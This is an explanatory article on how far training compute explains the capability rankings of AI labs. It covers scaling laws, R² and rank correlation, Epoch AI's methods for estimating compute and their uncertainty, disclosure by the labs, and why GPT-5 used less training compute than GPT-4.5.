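# Training compute and AI model rankings: how much of the order among labs it explains

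## What is being compared: training compute, capability rankings and variance explained

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Since the early 2020s, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have increased the compute used for their largest models several thousandfold, and their models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming have risen. Published statistical estimates of how much of that rise the extra compute accounts for can look contradictory. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put compute's share at 32% when they compared 809 models, and at 80–90% for the best-scoring models. Neither figure shows whether the lab with the biggest training run has the best model at a given time.

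### Training compute and the logarithmic scale

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total computation done, and FLOP/s measures its speed. A machine running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a day and would need about 317 years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act starts to treat a model as a possible "systemic risk" at that level, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP.

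Developers often don't disclose a model's total training compute, so outsiders estimate it, usually from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. The total depends partly on convention. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, counts pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and the training of any older model used as a component, but puts later fine-tuning in a separate column.

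Graphs of training compute almost always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Graphs use this scale because training compute varies so widely between models. In the figures that Mertens and colleagues use, Meta's Llama 2 70B took about $10^{23.9}$ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 an estimated $10^{27.6}$, roughly 5,000 times as much. On an ordinary axis 20 centimetres long, with GPT-4.5 at the right-hand end, Llama 2 70B would sit 0.04 millimetres from zero. "Log compute" means the exponent, which is 23.9 for Llama 2 70B and 27.6 for GPT-4.5.

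A second reason for using the logarithm is that performance tends to respond to multiplying compute rather than to adding a fixed amount of it.

### From compute to scores

That regularity goes by the name of a scaling law. Researchers first pinned it down for a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so that lower is better. In its simplest form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it,

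$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Subtract the floor, take logarithms of both sides, and the curve becomes a straight line:

$$\log(L - L_{\infty}) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

The slope is usually shallow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found an exponent of about 0.05, using a version of the formula without the floor. At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The constants also apply only to a particular way of training, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local description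 rather than a universal one.

Most capability rankings order finished models by their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), by an index that pools many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or by people's votes between two models' answers, as Arena ratings do, rather than by loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing developers by perplexity, which is another form of loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. But Kaplan also pointed out, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in that later stage, and rankings test those skills, so the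 lab with the lowest loss could still rank below its competitors.

Benchmark scores need one more adjustment because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Plotted against log compute, they tend to form an S-shaped curve that is flat while the model can do almost nothing, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum score. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reported this shape for two broad collections of tasks. Forecasts one order of magnitude beyond the fitted data were off by 6 percentage points on average, though scores on individual tasks were much more erratic than the totals.

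To straighten the S, analysts convert a score $y$ into log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} \approx a + b \log_{10} C$$

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mertens and colleagues estimated $b$ at 0.79, after allowing for a model's release period and developer. With that slope, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 10% to about 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. These gains are equal in log-odds but range from about 5 to 19 percentage points.

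### R² and rank correlation

To measure how well such a line fits, analysts usually quote R², or variance explained, which is the share of the differences in one quantity that a fitted model accounts for, from 0 to 1. Suppose four models used $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$, $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP and scored 30, 20, 50 and 60. Someone who didn't know how much compute each model used would do best to guess the average score, 40, every time, and the squared errors would add up to 1,000. The best straight line predicts 22, 34, 46 and 58, and its squared errors add up to 280, so R² is 1 − 280/1,000, or 0.72.

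"Explained" is used here in its statistical sense, which does not imply that compute caused 72% of the variation. The figure depends both on how strongly compute affects scores and on which models are in the sample.

R² is very high when the models share a design. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's design at several sizes. Within families that had a consistent training recipe, log compute explained more than 90% of the variation in a general capability score. However, each family had its own trend line because some turn compute into capability more efficiently than others, so models from different families can score very differently with the same compute.

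Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found something similar in a much larger collection of models. Models fresh from pretraining sometimes scored below others trained with less compute. But the upper edge of the scores after post-training (whatever training follows the main run on text) rose dependably with compute. Compute therefore looks like a better guide to how high a model could score than to the score it gets.

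Rank correlation compares only the order of the labs, not the size of the gaps between them. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. If five labs rank A, B, C, D, E by compute and B, A, C, D, E by capability, two labs are each one place out. The usual formula squares those differences, adds them to get 2, and gives 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The correlation can therefore be close to 1 even when the lab with the most compute does not rank first in capability.

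### Three questions that sound alike

People who ask whether compute "explains" AI rankings may mean any of three things. The first is whether, across all models, bigger training runs score higher. The second is whether growth in compute accounts for the rise of the best score over the years. The third is whether compute accounts for which lab is first on a given date.

Eight invented models show how far apart the answers can be. Four different labs release the last four in the same month.

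| Model | Released | Log compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2023 | 24.0 | 30 |
| Birch | 2024 | 25.0 | 40 |
| Cedar | early 2025 | 26.0 | 52 |
| Elm | late 2025 | 24.5 | 44 |
| Fir | June 2026 | 26.6 | 60 |
| Hazel | June 2026 | 26.7 | 63 |
| Larch | June 2026 | 26.8 | 62 |
| Maple | June 2026 | 26.9 | 61 |

Training compute explains most of the variance in capability across all eight models (R² = 0.94), even though Elm does far better than its compute would suggest. Compute also closely tracks progress in the record, which passes from Ash to Birch to Cedar to Hazel as compute grows 500-fold. Among those four models, R² is 0.99.

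Training compute hardly explains which lab leads. Among the four models of June 2026, R² is 0.04 and the rank correlation is 0.2. Maple used the most compute and came third, while Hazel came first with less compute than two of its rivals. With so few models, small changes in score can also shift these figures considerably. Swapping the scores of Larch and Maple, which are one point apart, would double the rank correlation to 0.4.

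Compute still matters at the top of this table. A straight line through all eight models rises about ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the June models differ in compute by only a factor of two, so the line predicts a gap of three points between Fir and Maple. Hazel scores 2.3 points above the line and Maple 1.7 below it, which is enough to change the order. Differences of that size matter little when the scores run from 30 to 63. A narrow range of compute weakens the correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. If any of the four labs had a tenth of its compute, the line would place it about ten points lower, outside the leading group. A weak correlation among the leaders is therefore compatible with compute having put them in that group.

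The "yes" on progress also needs care, because year of release fits the four record-holders at least as well as compute does, and so would anything else that grew steadily over the period, including better training methods. Real trends are ambiguous in the same way. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A plot of loss against date cannot by itself separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

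Actual rankings look much like the invented table. In ECI data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026, the best score rose from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best model was less than one point behind Claude Fable 5, and the 90% uncertainty interval around each score was about six points wide. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the top score for only 23 days, from 18 November 2025 until GPT-5.2 Pro beat it. When measurement leaves the order this uncertain, no predictor, including compute, could be expected to reproduce it reliably.

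The three questions matter to different groups. The EU's threshold relies only on the link between compute and capability across all models, because it is meant to catch powerful systems, whichever one is best. Governments that worry about falling behind care more about progress, and here Mertens and colleagues concluded that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. Investors who value one lab above another need to know how far compute explains which lab leads. Epoch AI's median projection in 2025 had the largest training cluster costing $200 billion by 2030, and a company that spends that much may take first place or only join the leading group. Labs with less money can hope to compete through efficiency, which Mertens and colleagues found helps small, cheap models most and the most capable models comparatively little.

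## How training compute is estimated, and how far off the estimates can be

Comparing labs by training compute requires a compute figure for every model, and the labs at the top of the rankings rarely publish one. Much of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI's database of models. When a developer reports a model's compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise, its staff try to calculate compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. If the developer doesn't disclose those details, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. The calculations are reliable when their inputs are public. Estimates inferred from scores can be roughly right and still be useless for studying rankings, because they assume the relationship between compute and performance that the study is meant to measure.

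### Counting operations

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two FLOP per parameter. During training a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and it takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

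$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A token counts each time the model trains on it.

Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI calculates

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Size alone is a bad stand-in for compute, because small models can be trained on enormous amounts of text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should work out whether the AI Act's compute thresholds apply to them, include two examples. A language model with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained on 3.3 trillion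 tokens and took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a little over half as much.

The factor of six is an approximation. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI added up the arithmetic layer by layer and got $7.0 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The short formula, with 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives $9.5 \times 10^{18}$, about 36% too high. Most of the gap comes from the model's embedding tables, which hold about 30% of its parameters but need almost no arithmetic because the model only looks up entries in them. These tables make up a much smaller share of a model the size of Llama 2 70B. On very long inputs, the formula gives too low a figure because it leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text.

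Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction. Parts of these models are split into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. $N$ in the formula must therefore be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token, rather than the total. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would need $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. An analyst who used the total would get $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating compute and discusses the need for standard methods.

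### Chips, time and utilization

Developers who won't disclose a model's size or training text may still disclose something about the hardware. The calculation is then

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilization}$$

Peak speed is a chip's theoretical maximum, and utilization is the share of that speed the training run achieved. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak speed.

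For Llama 2 70B, Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 1,000 chips running for 72 days. An A100 can perform about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in the number format that Meta used. With a utilization of 40%, Epoch AI gets

$$1{,}720{,}320 \times 3{,}600 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The operation count of $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ is about 9% higher than the hardware-based estimate. The two would be equal at a utilization of 43.5%, and the usual range of 30–50% would give hardware-based estimates between $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ and $9.7 \times 10^{23}$. So for this model, the difference between the methods is well within the uncertainty from utilization.

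Few developers document their models this well. Epoch AI's database has a utilization figure of this kind for only 63 of its 3,731 models, so the hardware method nearly always involves a guess. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Even a recorded utilization may not be an independent measurement. The database gives 41.92% for Llama 2 70B, exactly the figure implied by a total of $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Somebody seems to have chosen a total between the two estimates and calculated the utilization from it.

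The number format can matter more than utilization. Chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely, so one chip has several peak speeds. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on a single Nvidia V100 but doesn't give the format. Epoch AI reckons that this omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Sometimes training compute can be estimated only from the cost of the training run. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used between $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and it recorded a value of $3.4 \times 10^{25}$.

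The European Commission's guidelines let developers use either formula, counting operations or using chip time, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for developers, who can measure their own utilization, but outsiders' estimates are seldom as accurate.

The guidelines also specify that the total a developer checks against the threshold for systemic risk includes, among other things, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. Epoch AI's methods page puts fine-tuning in a separate column, but its guide to the database defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so two entries in the database may not cover the same stages of training.

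### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many leading models, outsiders know only the benchmark scores, not the model's size or the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI's staff then estimate compute from the scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. They then find the other model's score on the curve and read off how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach it. They take the median of the estimates from different benchmarks and, where possible, also consider how much hardware the developer had.

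Training methods improve over time, so a curve fitted to old models overstates the compute behind a new one. To limit the problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It still did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the estimate would probably have been too high. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These do extra computation while they answer, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

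Epoch AI tested the method by pretending not to know the compute of models for which it did have a figure:

| Model held out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.9 |
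| Llama 3 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 0.7 |

When the whole Llama 3 family was held out at once, the estimates ranged from half to about three times the true figure. Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

That's respectable for a method that needs no inside information. One of its results also has some outside support. The method gave an estimate of $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. When Epoch AI converted a similar price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet into compute, it got a range that includes $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

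Estimating training compute from benchmark scores can put models in the wrong order, because the method cannot distinguish an efficient model from one with a bigger training run. Qwen2 used three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, but the estimates put DeepSeek-V2 ahead because it scored as well as reference models with more than four times its compute.

Estimating compute from test scores can distort a study of rankings by hiding differences in efficiency between labs. Suppose that models trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP usually score 50 on a test, and that ten times the compute adds ten points. A lab with unusually good methods trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and it scores 60. An analyst who doesn't know the compute would use this trend to estimate it at $10^{26}$ FLOP. If the analyst then plots the model's score against that estimate, the point falls exactly on the trend line, so the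 higher score appears to come from ten times as much compute rather than better methods.

If every model's compute were estimated this way from a single benchmark, R² would be 1 regardless of how much compute the labs had actually used. Taking the median over several benchmarks weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. Using one set of benchmarks for the estimates and another for the ranking doesn't help either, since an efficient model will usually do well on both.

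Epoch AI warns researchers in its documentation to exclude such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, which they can do using the database's "Training compute estimation method" field.

Filtering on that field may not be enough, because benchmark results also influence some estimates indirectly. Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ instead, because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had inferred from benchmark scores, and adjusted upwards. Anyone studying rankings carefully would have to read the notes on individual models as well as that field.

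Whether inferred figures distort a result depends on the question. When Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, it added 11 inferred figures, including ones for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had left these out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most, but adding them made no noticeable difference to the overall result. The study tracked compute over time and did not include benchmark scores.

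### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI labels most of its entries to show how far off the figures might be. According to its *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so about nine in ten of the true values should lie within their intervals.

| Label | True value within a factor of | Range for an estimate of $10^{25}$ FLOP | Chance of wrong order if two estimates differ by 2× | Chance if they differ by 10× |
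|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 23% | 1% |
| Likely | 10 | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ | 36% | 12% |
| Speculative | 31 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 41% | 22% |

The last two columns give the chance that the model with the lower estimate actually used more compute. They are calculated from the bands, assuming that errors are independent across models and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. When two speculative estimates differ by a factor of two, their order is not much more reliable than a coin toss, and even with a tenfold difference it would be wrong about one time in five.

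An uncertainty band that spans a factor of nearly 1,000 from end to end matters little in a sample whose compute varies a millionfold, but it matters much more when the models come from a few labs with training runs of similar size.

The labels are coarse, though, and the true uncertainty is often smaller than they imply. A compute figure that the developer has published leaves little room for error, but it gets the same "Confident" label as one based on an assumed utilization. Llama 2 70B also has this label, and the two calculations of its training compute differ by only 9%. Each label reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label implies. However, Epoch AI notes that compute is usually the least certain of the three.

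Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 figure of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP as an example of a speculative estimate, because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time. Taken literally, the error band extends down to $6.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, below either figure for Llama 2 70B. That is hard to believe, since GPT-4 was so much stronger, but a study of compute and rankings can't narrow the band on those grounds, because that would again mean judging a model's compute by its performance.

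Even a wide uncertainty band may not contain the true value. Published figures for GPT-4.5 range from $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on Epoch AI's list of large models to the $10^{27.6}$ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used, a factor of about 60.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* marks speculative models on its graphs with a question mark. That warning is easily lost when someone downloads the data and runs a regression, because ordinary regression treats every compute figure as exact.

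Most models have no figure at all. By the count in its guide to the database, Epoch AI had a value for training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%. Coverage of the inputs was uneven:

| Information | Models with a value | Share of 3,731 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
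| Utilization (MFU) | 63 | 2% |

The database covers far more than chatbots, so 38% is not the coverage for language models in particular. The low coverage matters mainly because the gaps are concentrated among the labs that lead the rankings, rather than spread randomly.

### What the leading labs disclose

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them, but none of the nine estimates that Epoch AI rated as high-precision was for a model from these three labs. Those nine were for models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and xAI's Grok-3. For eight other models, all from OpenAI or Google, Epoch AI gave no estimate and judged only that they had probably reached the threshold. These included o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

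The weak estimates are often derived from the models' own scores, but a researcher who leaves them out when relating compute to rankings loses most of the models that have held the top places.

Companies disclosed more about training compute in 2024, then less in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether they disclose the compute used for their final training run. Several companies had revealed this number for the first time in the 2024 edition. A year later, the average score across all indicators had fallen from 58 to 41, and training compute was among the topics on which companies were most secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

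Part of the fall in the average may reflect the index itself, because the team changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Those changes less easily explain the secrecy about models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI zero for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Without a parameter count, nobody outside the company can count the operations used in training.

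Regulation may produce better compute figures, but researchers may never see them, because the European Commission must protect trade secrets. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks if they are training, or plan to train, a model that meets the systemic-risk criteria. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

On 4 December, Anthropic made the most informative disclosure about the flagship models of 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), he explained that labs usually keep these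 numbers secret for competitive reasons, but that Anthropic now thought the issue important enough to share this information anyway.

If McCandlish is right, most of the year's Claude models used less than a quarter of the $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Outsiders would also be likely to overestimate an efficient lab's compute if they judged it by the lab's results. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that it can't see their data.

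The announcement sets an upper limit for most of a group of models but gives no figure for any one of them. It does cover both pretraining and post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, which could include the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

Outside estimates for Mythos rest on long chains of assumptions. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, argued that Mythos and OpenAI's Spud were plausibly the first models large enough to make full use of $10^{27}$ FLOP. The commenter used the counting formula to work backwards from compute to model size. If the best ratio is 120 training tokens per active parameter, $10^{27}$ FLOP calls for about 1.2 trillion active parameters, and so probably at least 5–10 trillion in total.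 With half as many tokens per parameter, a model with the same number of active parameters would use half the compute. The calculation estimates what a run of that size would require, but it does not establish that either lab carried one out.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, as Cotra and Denain describe. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Kaplan called such disclosures rare when he published Anthropic's loss curve, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) mentions calls for Google to follow.

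Loss figures can't replace missing compute data, because better methods lower loss just as bigger training runs do. The labs' loss curves also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on different data (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

None of these disclosures gives a FLOP figure for an individual 2026 flagship model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's capability index as of September 2026, but Anthropic's statement does not establish whether training the model took more or less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

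## What the training-compute figure leaves out

Even an exact FLOP figure would cover only part of the computation that contributes to a model's performance. Published figures usually describe the run that produced the released version, and some cover only its pretraining. Labs also spend compute on reinforcement learning, on larger models that write training data for smaller ones, and on experiments and failed runs. Many models also use more compute when answering users, because they now reason at length first. Leaving these out can badly distort a comparison, as two OpenAI models released six months apart show.

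### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is still much stronger, scoring 150.0 on the ECI against 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the 12.4-point gap equals nearly eleven months of progress.

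OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either model, but a rough check supports Epoch AI's judgement. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that gives $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The evidence on GPT-5 is thinner. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI built GPT-5 on a base model from the time of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is $1 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If SemiAnalysis is right, and if reinforcement learning doubled the total, GPT-5 used at most $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is below the lower figure for GPT-4.5.

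GPT-5 also improved on GPT-4 by roughly as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but without the usual hundredfold increase in compute. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI noted that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

### Why less training compute was enough

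Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million.

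Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

Those dollar amounts are round numbers, not estimates for the two models. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. It also called the tenfold saving a rough figure, because it had limited data and the size of the effect varies between benchmarks.

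Anthropic's figures also show that models with nearly equal pretraining loss can differ in capability scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

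The reinforcement learning used to train o1 and an early version of o3 may have added little to their FLOP totals. Epoch AI assumed it took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Even an extra 30% is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude, which would barely move a model's point on a logarithmic graph. But each unit of compute added far more capability in reinforcement learning than in training the base model. The main problem with the total in this case is that it hides how a lab divided compute between the two stages, rather than that analysts left out some FLOP.

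OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, and every attempt costs more with a larger model. It also needs suitable practice problems, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon.

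Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article by the news site Transformer, that using around half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for serving users.

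### Compute spent while answering

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and no training figure includes the compute this uses. At two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a direct answer of 500 tokens from a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters takes $4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it takes $1.6 \times 10^{15}$, or 40 times as much. If the lab had trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, about 1.5 billion of these longer answers would use as much compute as the training run.

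Developers often let users adjust a model's effort setting, which changes how much compute it uses to answer a prompt. One model can then have several scores with the same training compute, so Epoch AI lists ECI entries by effort setting. At its "high" setting, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 138.8, about the same as GPT-4.5. Part of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 likewise comes from compute used to answer prompts, which a plot of scores against training FLOP leaves out.

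Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume greater capability comes from more pretraining, while major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

### Larger runs in 2026

Epoch AI expected the savings from post-training to be temporary. By one estimate, labs could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that rate, if post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling either one would then take as much compute as tripling the other. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It also warned that a shortage of good training text or practice problems could hinder this growth.

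The forecast appears to have been right about OpenAI. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest training run yet (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company used those GPUs for pretraining (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026).

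GPT-4.5's cluster may have had just as many GPUs, but newer chips are faster. If OpenAI used 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, at about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, a run of three to four months would use between $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. That is more than the top of the range for GPT-4.5 and close to the $10^{27}$ FLOP that You had not expected any new pretraining run to reach before 2027.

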